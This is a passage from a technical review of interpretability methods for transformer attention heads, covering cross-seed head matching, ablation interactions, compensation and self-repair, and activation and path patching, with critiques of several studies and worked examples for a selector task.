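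In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) match heads by where they attend. They trained 26 small architectures up to 50 times each from different seeds and recorded every head's attention pattern on a fixed set of prompts. They then paired each head in one model with the head that had the most similar patterns in the same layer of another model. In an eight-layer model, the average similarity of these pairs was close to 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in early layers, where Sahasrabudhe's candidates are, should therefore be easier to match than those in the middle of a deep network.

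The matching procedure gives every head a best match, even if it is a bad one, and can match two heads in one model to the same head in another. Two heads can also attend to the same place and copy different things from it. Bali and colleagues found that in later layers the heads with the poorest matches tended to matter more when ablated, though the correlations were small and noisy. A study that keeps only the well-matched heads could therefore leave out important ones.

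For a selector task, the natural criterion for matching heads across seeds is attention to the selector from the position where the model writes the target, or failing that, from any later position. Matching by ΔL would be circular. If the four heads in a layer have the same average effect, and effects vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 nats, then the largest effect in each seed will exceed the mean of the other three by about 0.27 nats on average, by chance alone. Matching by attention avoids this because the ablation results aren't used to choose the head. The difference between the matched head's share and the average share of the other three can then be calculated for each seed, and ten seeds are enough for an ordinary significance test.

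### A ranking averaged by head number

In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) study a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce, by whether a top quark started them. It has four layers of four heads that process the particles. Rai and Ganguly zeroed each of these 16 heads in five models trained with different seeds and averaged the drop in the model's score for top-quark jets. Head 1 of the first layer caused the largest drop, 1.491 ± 0.051, followed by head 3 of the second layer with 1.469 ± 0.054. The same six heads ranked highest in all five models, though their order varied. Rai and Ganguly take this as evidence that the circuit reflects the task and the data rather than the random initialisation.

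But they don't mention matching heads between seeds when they describe the ablations, and without matching, the agreement is too close to be a coincidence. Renumbering the heads the same way in every layer gives an equally likely starting network. There are 24 ways to renumber them, and each would turn these six heads into a different set. If the initial weights were independent, the chance of four more models agreeing with the first would be at most 1 in 24⁴, or about 1 in 330,000.

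Rai and Ganguly also report suspiciously small standard deviations, between 0.050 and 0.056, both for heads that matter a great deal and for heads that hardly matter. Suppose that in every seed one head in a layer has an effect of 1.5 and the other three have 0.3, and that the index of that head varies randomly between seeds. Each head index would then average about 0.6 over many seeds, with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

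The seeds may have changed the order of the training data but not the initial weights. The five models differ slightly in performance, and Singh and colleagues' experiments suggest that shared initial weights can favour the same head each time. Rai and Ganguly may also have matched the heads without describing it, or the ± figures may reflect the choice of 5,000 test jets more than the choice of seed. If the initial weights were the same, the five models are closer to one replication than to five. Comparing the initial weights of the five runs would show whether they were the same.

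Their other control is easier to fix. They kept only the circuit's six top heads, zeroed the other ten, and measured how often the model scored a random top-quark jet above a random background jet. It did so 95.3% of the time, compared with 97.9% for the full model. Of 200 random sets of six heads, 8 did at least as well as the circuit. These sets were drawn without regard to layer, so part of the circuit's advantage may come from which layers its heads are in. Only 96 sets have the same number of heads in each layer as the circuit, so testing all of them would take less than half as many evaluations as the 200 random draws.

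## Heads that share the work or stand in for one another

Attention heads often do overlapping or connected work, so removing them one at a time is not always enough to find the ones that route information. A head can carry the selector and still have a ΔL of zero if a second head carries it too.

### The interaction between two heads

Suppose a model fully trained on the ten-candidate task had a loss plateau at 2.30 nats and ended with a loss near zero. Suppose also that heads A and B both copy the selector to the position where the model writes the target, and the later layers need only one copy. Removing either head alone leaves the loss unchanged, but removing both returns it to 2.30.

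Now suppose heads A and B form a chain, as in an induction circuit. A copies the selector to an intermediate position, and B copies it from there to the target. Removing either head raises the loss by 2.30 nats, and removing both raises it by the same amount, because removing one already stops the selector from reaching the target.

The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

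I(A, B) = ΔL(A and B) − ΔL(A) − ΔL(B)

| Arrangement | ΔL(A) | ΔL(B) | ΔL(A and B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head will do | 0 | 0 | 2.30 | +2.30 |
| Chain | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | −2.30 |

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call a group of components an OR gate if they can replace each other and an AND gate if the model needs them all together. They argue that methods based on removing components find every part of an AND gate but can miss parts of an OR gate. Methods that start from a corrupted run and restore components find every part of an OR gate but can miss parts of an AND gate.

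Components can also each contribute a separate share, which Chen and colleagues call an ADDER gate. Their interaction is then zero in logits but can be positive in loss. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the logit of the right target, and the other nine targets stay at 0. The loss is 0.02 nats with both heads intact, 0.37 with one removed, and 2.30 with both removed. The interaction is +1.58 nats, which looks like redundancy even though each head supplies half of the logit. If each head adds only 1, as it might partway through the drop, the interaction is just +0.18 nats. The two heads would therefore seem to become more redundant during training merely because their outputs grew, so it's worth computing the interaction in both logits and loss.

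The sign also needs careful interpretation, because papers describe it differently. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) applies the same formula to groups of heads and MLP units in medical language models, and interprets a negative value as redundancy. Its clearest case is −1.81, where the single effects add up to about 7.6. But components in a chain would also give a negative value, and two components that can fully replace each other would give a positive one.

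In the name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examined 36 pairs in which one head supplies information to a later head that helps suppress the repeated name. All 36 interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503, as expected when heads act in a chain. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) found its strongest "synergy" between induction heads and these same suppressing heads. It also found three heads that had almost no effect when ablated alone but contributed in pairs. Because papers can label similar interactions as either redundancy or synergy, it is safer to report the single and joint effects themselves.

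### Keeping one head and removing the rest

An ordinary ablation removes one head to test whether the other heads in its layer can do the job without it. The reverse ablation removes all the other heads in the layer to test whether the remaining one can do the job alone.

Singh and colleagues ran both tests on the eight second-layer heads of their trained model. Removing even the strongest, Head 3, lowered accuracy by only about 1%. With Head 3 as the only active head in the layer, the model was still about 98% accurate. With only Head 2 active, accuracy was 75%, compared with 50% on the plateau.

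So removing Head 3 alone or the other seven together lowers accuracy by only a point or two, but removing all eight would presumably leave the model guessing, a drop of about 50 points. Singh and colleagues describe the heads as additive because the loss kept falling as they switched heads on in order of strength. This fits the logit example, where heads whose contributions simply add up can look redundant once the model is confident.

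Singh and colleagues also checked whether the weaker heads specialised in the sequences Head 3 got wrong. On its own, Head 3 failed on 1,553 of the 78,400 training sequences. Head 5 got 64.65% right overall but only 56.41% on those failures, which suggests that the sequences were just harder. In a separate test of how heads copied labels, they found some signs of specialisation, and they leave the question open.

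The reverse test was just as useful in the first layer, which had three previous-token heads. Removing them one at a time made only Head 2 look important. The reverse test kept one first-layer head and one second-layer head at a time, with the second layer's value vectors fixed to those from the intact model. It showed that Heads 1 and 5 could each support at least one strong induction head too. The best pair reached 90% accuracy.

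Keep-one-only ablation has its own weaknesses. A head that succeeds alone may contribute little in the intact model, and removing seven heads gives the later layers inputs much less like those seen in training than removing one does. The test also misses AND gates, where the model needs information from two heads at once. Neither head can succeed alone, so both could appear unused. For the same reason, the other layers have to stay intact, or the test would break every computation that depends on a chain of heads across layers.

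### Four heads that matter together

The most detailed example of heads sharing work during training comes from *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model, with eight layers of 16 heads, on simple stories. About a tenth of the training examples contained a secret codeword, one of 512, that the model had to recall later in the text.

Xu chose which heads to ablate without using any ablation results. For each head, Xu took the output at the position where the model answers and measured how many directions it spread over across 2,000 examples. A value near 1 means the output points the same way whatever the codeword is. In the run with seed 42, the value for four first-layer heads rose from about 2 at step 400 to above 20 by step 1,000, as the model learned the task. These heads also gave 14 to 27% of their attention to the codeword's first appearance, compared with 3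 to 5% for the control heads.

At step 4,000, zeroing heads gave these results:

| Heads removed | Accuracy on the codeword | Drop in accuracy | Loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | – | 1.706 |
| L0H3 | 0.831 | 0.012 | 1.712 |
| L0H6 | 0.807 | 0.036 | 1.740 |
| L0H14 | 0.772 | 0.071 | 1.715 |
| L0H15 | 0.596 | 0.247 | 1.725 |
| All four | 0.151 | 0.692 | 1.823 |
| Four other first-layer heads | 0.847 | −0.004 | 1.802 |
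| All 16 first-layer heads | 0.129 | 0.714 | 3.963 |

Removing the four heads one at a time produces drops in codeword accuracy that add up to 0.366, while removing them together produces a drop of 0.692, so the interaction is +0.33. Anyone who tested only single heads would have found one important head, L0H15, and might have dismissed L0H3 as noise. General damage can't explain the joint drop, because the matched control raised the loss on ordinary text almost as much as removing the four heads did but left codeword accuracy unchanged.

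Single ablations test whether the model can do without a head, so they can't support Xu's conclusion that none of the four heads is sufficient alone. Finding out whether L0H15 is sufficient would require keeping it and ablating the others. The positive interaction also doesn't show how the heads divide the work. Each head may carry the whole codeword, or each may add part of the evidence, with accuracy staying high until most of that evidence is gone.

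At step 800, removing the four heads cut accuracy from 0.982 to 0.396, and the matched control again had no effect. Removing all 16 first-layer heads cut accuracy to 0.135. Other heads in the layer may therefore have carried some of the codeword at that stage, although removing the whole layer also does a lot of general damage. Xu lists no single ablations for step 800, so we can't calculate the interaction there or tell whether the overlap grew.

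The paper also gives conflicting accuracies for step 800. The ablation table lists 0.982, which would put step 800 at the end of the rise, but the description of the same run gives 0.5 at that step and 0.92 at step 1,000. If the description is right, the ablation was done mid-transition.

### The same task in six seeds

Xu repeated the selection on five more seeds. Only seed 42 had all its chosen heads in the first layer. The other seeds each had four to six chosen heads, in the last three of the eight layers.

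A table in the same paper shows that removing one seed's heads from another seed's model can reduce accuracy, although a figure caption reports no effect. Removing the seed 271 model's own four heads cut its accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273, while removing the first-layer heads chosen for seed 42 (heads 3, 6, 14 and 15) instead cut it to 0.251. Removing seed 271's heads from the seed 42 model changed accuracy by at most 0.005.

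Xu takes the table to mean that both models use those four first-layer heads. The models started from independent weights, so this would be a strange coincidence, since there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads from 16. A likelier explanation is that removing almost any four first-layer heads harms seed 271. The control for that model removed heads only from the last two layers, so it can't rule this out. Removing ten random sets of four first-layer heads would test it.

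Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found similar overlap in models with four layers of four heads, the same shape as Sahasrabudhe's. Ye trained ten such models to sort lists of numbers and tested them on lists longer than those in training. Ye studied components that had large gradients but small effects when removed. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8.

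Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but that figure divides the joint drop by the average single drop, when it should divide by the sum of the single drops. Ye's counts come to about 3.5 such heads per seed, so the single drops would add up to roughly 11 points and the ratio would be nearer 4. The result also varied widely between seeds. In one, the average single removal slightly improved accuracy, while the joint removal reduced it to zero. In another, the average single drop was 9 points and the joint drop was only 14, less than the sum of two average single drops.

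### Compensation within a forward pass

Later components can also compensate for a removed head, which hides the damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They measured each layer's direct effect, the amount its output adds to the answer's logit without passing through any further layers. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, a later attention layer's direct effect grew substantially. Some MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, might have explained why the model learned backups, but the researchers had trained it without dropout.

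Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct answer's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token.

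Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation, which scales up the residual vector when removing a head shortens it. Suppose the right answer has a logit of 10, of which the removed head supplied 0.5, and the scaling factor rises by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalisation makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. They recommend holding the normalisation factor fixed during an ablation, or at least avoiding zero ablation, which changes the factor most.

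Another part comes from later neurons that partly cancel the head's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. The neuron isn't a backup in any useful sense. Removing it alone would raise the logit by 0.7x, so a negative ΔL for a later component suggests this kind of cancellation.

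Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that this kind of standing opposition explains self-repair generally. They turned a component's signal down in steps, through zero to its opposite, instead of deleting the component. If a backup switches on only in an emergency, its response should stay flat at first and then rise, but they mostly found responses proportional to the signal removed. Of the 81 later neurons and similar units they tested across four language models, 52 opposed the signal in this way and 16 reinforced it. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern, and all seven opposed the signal. Straight lines also predicted the responses at intermediate steps reasonably well, although another smooth curve might have done so too.

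### Telling redundancy from compensation

In redundancy, the second head already supplies the information in the intact model and its output stays the same when the first head is ablated, whereas in compensation some later output changes. Both can give a small ΔL when one head is ablated and a large ΔL when both are, so the interaction can't distinguish them.

Freezing can. The experimenter records head B's output in the intact model, then removes head A while holding B at the recorded output. For idealised versions of the ten-candidate task, with A in an earlier layer than B, the loss increases would be:

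| Relationship | A removed | A removed, B frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Both carry the selector | 0 | 0 |
| B takes over when A is gone | 0 | 2.30 |
| Chain from A to B | 2.30 | 0 |

In the chain, freezing B restores the information that A would have supplied, so the loss increase disappears.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to the name-completion circuit. Removing the three main heads that write the correct name lowered its lead over the other name only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing those backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered the lead by another 0.57 logits, so their response was helping to maintain performance. Removing all eleven heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

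Gong and colleagues also show that a perfectly dormant backup head can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant one in any measurement of single heads in the intact model. They therefore remove a known group of heads first, then look for heads whose ablation effect has grown. With normalisation held fixed, the known backups kept about 80% of that growth, so rescaling accounted for only a small part of it.

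This seems to conflict with *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, which tested four of the backup heads and found that each had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were present. The other backups may have compensated when each one was removed alone, or the results may differ because the two studies intervened in different ways.

Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so removing one can't change what the others compute in the same forward pass. Ye suggests that the overlapping components compensate for one another, but 21 of the 35 heads in that category were in the second layer, and heads in the same layer can only be redundant with each other. This also applies to Xu's four first-layer heads, though a later layer could still compensate for losing any of them.

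Direct measurements of compensation during a plateau and drop are hard to find. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) comes closest. It describes a head in GPT-2 whose self-repair grew as the model was trained further on the name-completion task. The paper suggests that dropout and a growing number of backup heads caused this, but does not test that explanation.

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* tracked how heads can come to oppose one another during training in a minimal three-head transformer. When one head specialised in a new feature, the value weights of the others shifted to oppose that feature, which cancelled an unwanted side effect of the attention the first head still placed elsewhere. Removing the specialised head at that point would leave the opposing outputs with nothing to cancel, so its ΔL could overstate the information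 it carried.

### An affordable order of tests

The first step is to ablate each head individually at every checkpoint. The second is to ablate every pair of heads within each layer, which reveals two heads that can replace each other. Pair ablation misses cases where three heads can each do the job, because removing any two leaves one that works. Keep-one-only ablation, which removes all the heads but one, can detect these cases.

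In a layer of four heads, this means four single removals, six pair removals and four tests that keep only one head. Removing the whole layer as well brings the total to 15, which covers every possible combination. A model with four such layers needs 60 evaluations per checkpoint, or 1,200 for 20 checkpoints. Each of Xu's 16-head layers has 65,535 possible combinations, but the single, pair and keep-one-only tests total only 152.

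Chains run between layers, and every head in a simple chain has a large ΔL, so it is enough to test cross-layer pairs of heads with large single effects and then freeze the later head to confirm the link. Compensation needs a separate check, because a head may have a small ΔL if later heads make up for its removal. This check removes each early head while freezing all the later heads, which takes one more evaluation per head. If ΔL is much larger with the later heads frozen, it is worth looking for the particular head that compensates.

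Sahasrabudhe's first layer is a good place to try this. At K = 20, the four loss increases measured there mid-transition add up to 4.87 nats, but perfect use of the selector lowers the loss by only 3.00. The heads therefore can't each carry a separate share of the selector, and they can't form a chain because they are all in one layer. Either the model needs several of them together or much of each increase is general damage. Keeping only L0H3 in that layer could also stop the model from finding the 20 candidates, so the test should measure the loss from choosing among them. If that loss stayed well below 3.00 nats with L0H3 alone and returned to 3.00 with each of the other heads alone, L0H3 would be the only head in its layer that could support the choice by itself.

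## Testing by patching whether a head carries the information

L0H3 might not carry the selector even if it were the only first-layer head that could support the choice by itself. Heads in later layers could be reading the selector from its original position, with L0H3 supplying something else they need, such as a signal that it is time to write the target. Researchers test what a head's output contains by replacing it with the head's output on a different input and checking whether the answer changes to match that input.

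### What a routing claim requires

A head routes the selector only if it reads from a position where the selector is available, its output varies with the selector, and later layers use that variation to choose the target. A rise in loss after ablation doesn't establish any of these conditions, because removing a head with a constant output can also raise the loss.

A model's activations can contain information that has no effect on its answers, so detecting information there does not show that later layers use it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied a 7-billion-parameter model doing addition. Simple classifiers trained on its activations at the end of the prompt predicted whether a given column received a carry with 71 to 74% accuracy, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. Dalton then shifted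 the activations along the classifier's direction to the value typical of the opposite carry. This changed the model's preference between the two corresponding answers by no more than 0.004 nats compared with random shifts of the same size.

### The patching procedure

Patching tests whether the head's output varies with the selector and whether later layers use it. In the selector task, it works like this:

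1. Choose two inputs with the same base string B and different selectors, z and z′. Call their targets a and a′.
2. Run the model on (B, z′) and save the output of the head under test.
3. Run the model on (B, z), replace that head's output with the saved one, and let everything after it run as usual.
4. Measure whether the model still favours a or has moved to a′.

Resample ablation swaps in a head's output the same way, but draws the second input at random. In this patching test, the two inputs differ only in the selector, so any difference between the head's two outputs must come from the selector.

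The usual measure is the logit difference:

LD = logit(a′) − logit(a)

patching effect = LD(patched) − LD(unpatched)

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend this measure over probability or accuracy. It responds roughly linearly to changes in the residual stream and is unaffected by anything that raises both answers equally, such as a head that makes all K candidates more likely.

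Dividing by the distance between the two unpatched runs gives a fraction that is comparable across checkpoints:

fraction switched = (LD(patched) − LD(z)) / (LD(z′) − LD(z))

LD(z) and LD(z′) are the logit differences of the unpatched model on the two inputs. The fraction is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if the model favours a′ as strongly as it would with z′ in the input.

Targets have four characters, and the simplest version of the test scores only the first, which the model predicts at the second separator. The two targets must then start with different characters. To score whole targets, one can add up the log-probabilities of the four characters and patch the head at every position that predicts one of them. Both runs then need the same preceding target characters, so that they differ only in the selector.

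### Switching, spreading or staying put

The following invented numbers are for a fully trained model with K = 10. LD is calculated from whole-target log-probabilities.

| Result of the patch | P(a) | P(a′) | P(each of the other eight) | LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.51 |
| Switches to a′ | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.01 | +4.51 |
| Spreads over the candidates | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
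| Splits between a and a′ | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Stays at a | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.51 |

If the answer switches, the head's output contains enough information about the selector for later layers to pick the other target. A first-layer head like L0H3 must have read that information from the selector's own positions, because no earlier head could have moved it. A head in a later layer could have read it from an intermediate position where an earlier head had put it.

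If the probability spreads over all the candidates, the patched output stopped the model from choosing the old target but wasn't enough to make it choose a new one. This could happen if the head carries only one of the selector's two characters. Suppose z is "a3" and z′ is "b7". Patching a head that carries only the first character gives the later layers "b3", which may not be a valid selector. If it is valid, the model might choose a third target. Using pairs of selectors that differ in only one character avoids this problem.

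If the probability is split between a and a′, this suggests that several heads carry copies of the selector and that these copies no longer match. The logit difference is 0 both when the probability is split evenly between a and a′ and when it is spread evenly over all K targets, so recording the probabilities of all K targets helps distinguish the two cases.

A patch that leaves the answer at a is harder to interpret. The head's output may not depend on the selector, which can be checked by comparing the two saved outputs. If they differ, later layers may not use the difference, or other heads may carry the original selector and outweigh the patched head. Patching several heads together tests the last possibility. If patching all four first-layer heads at the second separator still leaves the answer at a, the later layers must be getting the selector by another route, perhaps by reading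 it from its original position.

This outcome is especially informative when ablating the head greatly increases the loss. If the head's output is the same for both selectors, the model needs the head for something else.

A complete switch has a smaller effect in the middle of the transition. If the model gives the right target a probability of 0.30 and divides the rest evenly among the other nine, LD is −1.35, and a complete switch has an effect of 2.70 instead of 9.02. The fraction switched corrects for this, but it is useless on the plateau, where LD is close to zero for both inputs and the fraction is one small, noisy number divided by another.

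### Shuffling the selector after an ablation

A simpler check, which needs no saved activations, is to measure the z-shuffle gap after ablating a head. The gap is most informative alongside the ablated model's loss:

| Loss after ablation | z-shuffle gap after ablation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About ln K | About 0 | The model no longer uses the selector but still finds the candidates |
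| Well above ln K | About 0 | The model no longer uses the selector, and the ablation did other damage |
| Well above ln K | Large | The model still uses the selector, and the damage is elsewhere |
| Below ln K | Above 0 | The model still uses at least part of the selector information |

For the fully trained models that Sahasrabudhe ablated, the losses were above ln K, so only the gap could distinguish the two middle rows. Suppose zeroing L0H3 at K = 20 gives a loss of 3.7 nats. If shuffling the selectors leaves the loss at 3.7, the model has stopped using them. If shuffling raises it to 6.5, the selectors still have a large effect on the answer, and L0H3 can't be their only carrier.

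The gap can be negative if the ablated model consistently chooses the target for some other selector, because shuffling would then occasionally make its choice correct.

Even when the gap is zero, patching is still needed to rule out a head that only marks the selector's position. Such a head would produce the same output for z and z′.

### Path patching

After an ordinary patch, everything downstream of the head can respond. As *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) points out, a patched head could act on the logits directly or by changing what later components do. Ordinary patching measures the combined effect of these routes, so *HydraHead* (2026) is misleading when it describes the method as measuring a component's direct effect on the output.

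Path patching limits the change to one route. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced the version below to study how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. Suppose we want to know whether L0H3 passes the selector to a particular third-layer head, L2H1:

1. Run the model on (B, z) and on (B, z′), and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on (B, z) again, with L0H3's output taken from the (B, z′) run and every other head frozen at its (B, z) output. Save the input that L2H1 would receive.
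3. Run it on (B, z) once more with nothing frozen, but give L2H1 the saved input. Measure the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in step 2 blocks every route from L0H3 to L2H1 that passes through a third head. The MLP blocks and normalisation layers are not frozen, so L0H3 can still affect L2H1 through them.

One can also patch the input to only L2H1's query, keys or values. An effect through the query would mean that the selector determines where L2H1 attends, perhaps by directing it to the matching part of B. An effect through the values would mean that L2H1 copies the selector onward. Sahasrabudhe's model has 96 pairs of an earlier and a later head, so testing all three inputs for each pair takes 288 tests per checkpoint. That is feasible, but it makes sense to start with heads whose ordinary patches have an effect.

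Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that ordinary patching can't. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, head A might affect the answer only through head B, or it might affect the answer directly while B amplifies or weakens the signal. Only the second arrangement has a direct path from A to the output.

Some experiments called path patching don't isolate a path in this way. In their study of particle jets, Rai and Ganguly replaced one head's output and measured the length of the resulting change in a later head's output vector. They let the components in between respond, so the effect may have passed through other heads. A large change also shows only that the later head's output depends on the earlier head, not that the final answer does.

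### Attention patterns as supporting evidence

A head's attention pattern shows where it could have read its information, but not whether its output matters, which patching can show. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports an example from TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer had equally concentrated attention, with a normalised entropy of 0.22, where 1 means perfectly even attention. Ablating one had a large effect, while ablating the other had almost none.

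The same study found that ablation and patching can point to different layers. Among the heads numbered 2, ablation had its largest effect in layer 0 and patching in layer 6. The two results can both be right, because an early head can supply something the whole computation needs while the information that distinguishes two inputs is concentrated in a later head.

Attention is more useful for ruling heads out, at least in the first layer. A first-layer head that gives almost no attention to the selector from any later position is very unlikely to be moving it. This inference fails in later layers because an earlier head may have copied the selector to another position.

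### When removing and restoring disagree

Removing a component tests whether the model needs it (necessity). Restoring the component's normal output in a run that has gone wrong tests whether that output is enough to bring back the right answer (sufficiency). The two tests can give opposite results for the same component.

Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained two-layer transformers on two copying tasks. Each input contained four labelled strings of five symbols, followed by a fifth string without a label. In some inputs the label was always the string's first symbol (copy-first), and in others it was always the last (copy-last). The model had to work out the rule from the examples. One training schedule began with 90% copy-last inputs and gradually shifted to an even mix.

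In models trained on this schedule, replacing the second attention layer's output with its average lowered accuracy on copy-first to 2.06% but left accuracy on copy-last at 99.1%, so copy-last didn't seem to depend on that layer.

For the restoring test, the researchers relabelled the examples according to the other rule, which cut accuracy on the original answer to about 3%. They then restored parts of the model to their values from the original input and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back:

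| Part restored in the second layer | Copy-first recovered | Copy-last recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Attention queries | 0% | 0% |
| Attention keys | 81.2% | 39.0% |
| Attention values | 19.7% | 19.3% |
| Attention keys and values | 100% | 100% |
| MLP input | 54.9% | 89.3% |

So the second attention layer was sufficient for copy-last, although removing it had done almost no harm. Bruijns and colleagues explain that the layer isn't needed because the first attention layer has already written the answer where the second layer's MLP block reads it.

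The results could also occur if these models copy the last symbol by default, unless the second attention layer signals that the rule is copy-first. Removing the layer would then leave copy-last correct and make copy-first wrong, except when a string starts and ends with the same symbol. With 50 possible symbols, that happens 2% of the time, which fits the measured 2.06%. Restoring the layer's keys and values would work because it removes the false copy-first signal created by the relabelled examples.

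On this account, the layer carries information about the rule in both tasks, but ablating it didn't reveal this in copy-last because the model's default answer, the last symbol, is correct there. The models did put most of their probability on the last symbol early in training, even for copy-first inputs. Counting how often the ablated model gives the last symbol on copy-first inputs would test the idea.

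The MLP result also needs careful interpretation, because the MLP block reads the residual stream after the attention layer has added its output. Restoring the MLP's input therefore restores whatever attention contributed to it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this problem applies generally to restoring later components.

A selector task could have the same problem if one selector were much more common in training than the others. The model might choose that selector's target by default, and it would then still answer that selector's examples correctly after the routing head was removed.

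Patching between z and z′ makes the conflict easier to see, because both are ordinary inputs with known answers. If the probability of a falls, this shows that the model was relying on the head's original output. If the probability of a′ rises, this shows that the new output is enough to select the other target. When the probability spreads over the candidates, a becomes less likely but a′ does not become more likely.

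### Patching heads as a model learns modular arithmetic

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, applied head patching to a sudden transition in a 48-layer transformer, with eight heads per layer, that they trained on arithmetic modulo 97. Models trained on this task often memorise the training examples first and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

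The study describes four stages, at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. To score a head, the researchers ran the model on two arithmetic problems and copied the head's output from one run to the other at the position where the model gives its answer. The score is the patching effect defined above, where a and a′ are the answers to the two problems.

At step 1,000, when the model had memorised the training examples, heads with high scores were scattered across all 48 layers. By step 10,000, as the model began to generalise, the scores of many middle-layer heads had fallen. At step 100,000, the high scores were in the first 16 and last 16 layers. A separate ablation was consistent with this final pattern, since skipping the heads in the middle 16 layers had almost no effect on accuracy, while skipping those in the early or late layers sharply reduced it.

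However, the paper also says the scores were computed "on the fully trained networks", which contradicts its account of four stages. If the scores all came from finished models, they would show where the important heads ended up but not how the pattern developed. The paper is also inconsistent about which layers are inactive, giving layers 16 to 31 in the main text and roughly 4 to 44 in an appendix. The broad claim that many middle layers are unnecessary at the end of training is therefore better supported than the claim about how they became unnecessary.

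Even if the scores do come from the four checkpoints, those checkpoints are too far apart to show the order in which heads became important. The step count increases tenfold from each checkpoint to the next, and only one falls in the stage when generalisation emerges.

The scores are also harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues drew new values for both numbers in the problem. Suppose the first problem is 20 + 30 = 50 and the second is 40 + 5 = 45. Patching a head that carries only the first number should produce 40 + 30 = 70, which is neither of the answers used in the score. The head could therefore carry the first number perfectly and still get a low score. Changing one number at a time and scoring the correct answer to the changed problem would fix this.

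### Choosing pairs of inputs

A patch can only detect information that differs between the two inputs. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives an example from GPT-2 small. Corrupting the inputs to heads 5.6 and 6.1 made the model less likely to continue with a number, but patching those heads from another input that also called for a number had no effect. The heads therefore helped determine that a number should come next, but not which number.

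For the selector task, it helps to use several kinds of pairs. Pairs that differ only in z test whether a head carries the selector, and pairs that differ only in B test whether it also carries part of the base string. If L0H3 carries only the selector, patching in its output from (B′, z) should leave the answer to (B, z) unchanged. If the patch moves probability away from the K candidates for B, the head probably has a second function, which could explain why ablating it raises the loss above ln K.

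Reporting the average effect over all pairs first avoids the bias of keeping only pairs where the model gets both answers right, which would favour base strings that the model had learned unusually well. Mid-transition, keeping only those pairs would also discard most of the data. Sahasrabudhe's K = 20 model was right on about half of the targets just before the halfway point, so if its errors were independent, it would get both answers right in only about a quarter of random pairs.

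The second input also has to lower the evidence for the original answer. Rai and Ganguly tried to make top-quark jets look less top-like by replacing some of their particles with particles from other jets. But half of those other jets also came from top quarks, and on average the altered jets looked slightly more top-like than the originals. This made the denominator of their recovery score negative and reversed the score's sign.

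Suppose the score for "top quark" is 3.0 on the original jet, 3.2 on the altered jet, and 3.3 after a head's original output is restored. The fraction recovered is (3.3 − 3.2) / (3.0 − 3.2) = −0.5, even though the patch raised the score. Reporting the three raw scores alongside the fraction makes such sign reversals easy to spot.

### Unnatural activations and dormant pathways

Like resample ablation, patching can create an unnatural combination of head outputs, because the patched head's output reflects z′ while the others reflect z. As a basic check of the code, copying a head's output from a second run on the same input should change nothing.

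Patching only part of an output raises a different problem, which is that it can activate dormant pathways, routes through the model that are inactive on ordinary inputs. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) lists these pathways among the known risks of patching.

Suppose a head outputs two numbers. The first depends on the selector, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0, but changing it would strongly affect later layers. The output is (1, 0) for z and (−1, 0) for z′. Patching the whole output gives (−1, 0), and the answer correctly stays the same.

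Now suppose the experimenter patches only the part of the output along the diagonal direction, (1, 1). The result is (0, −1). The second number now has a value it takes on neither input, so the answer may switch even though the head plays no part in routing the selector. Patching the whole output is therefore a safer way to test a head, and any result from a narrower patch needs to be confirmed with a whole-output patch.

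### Patching between checkpoints

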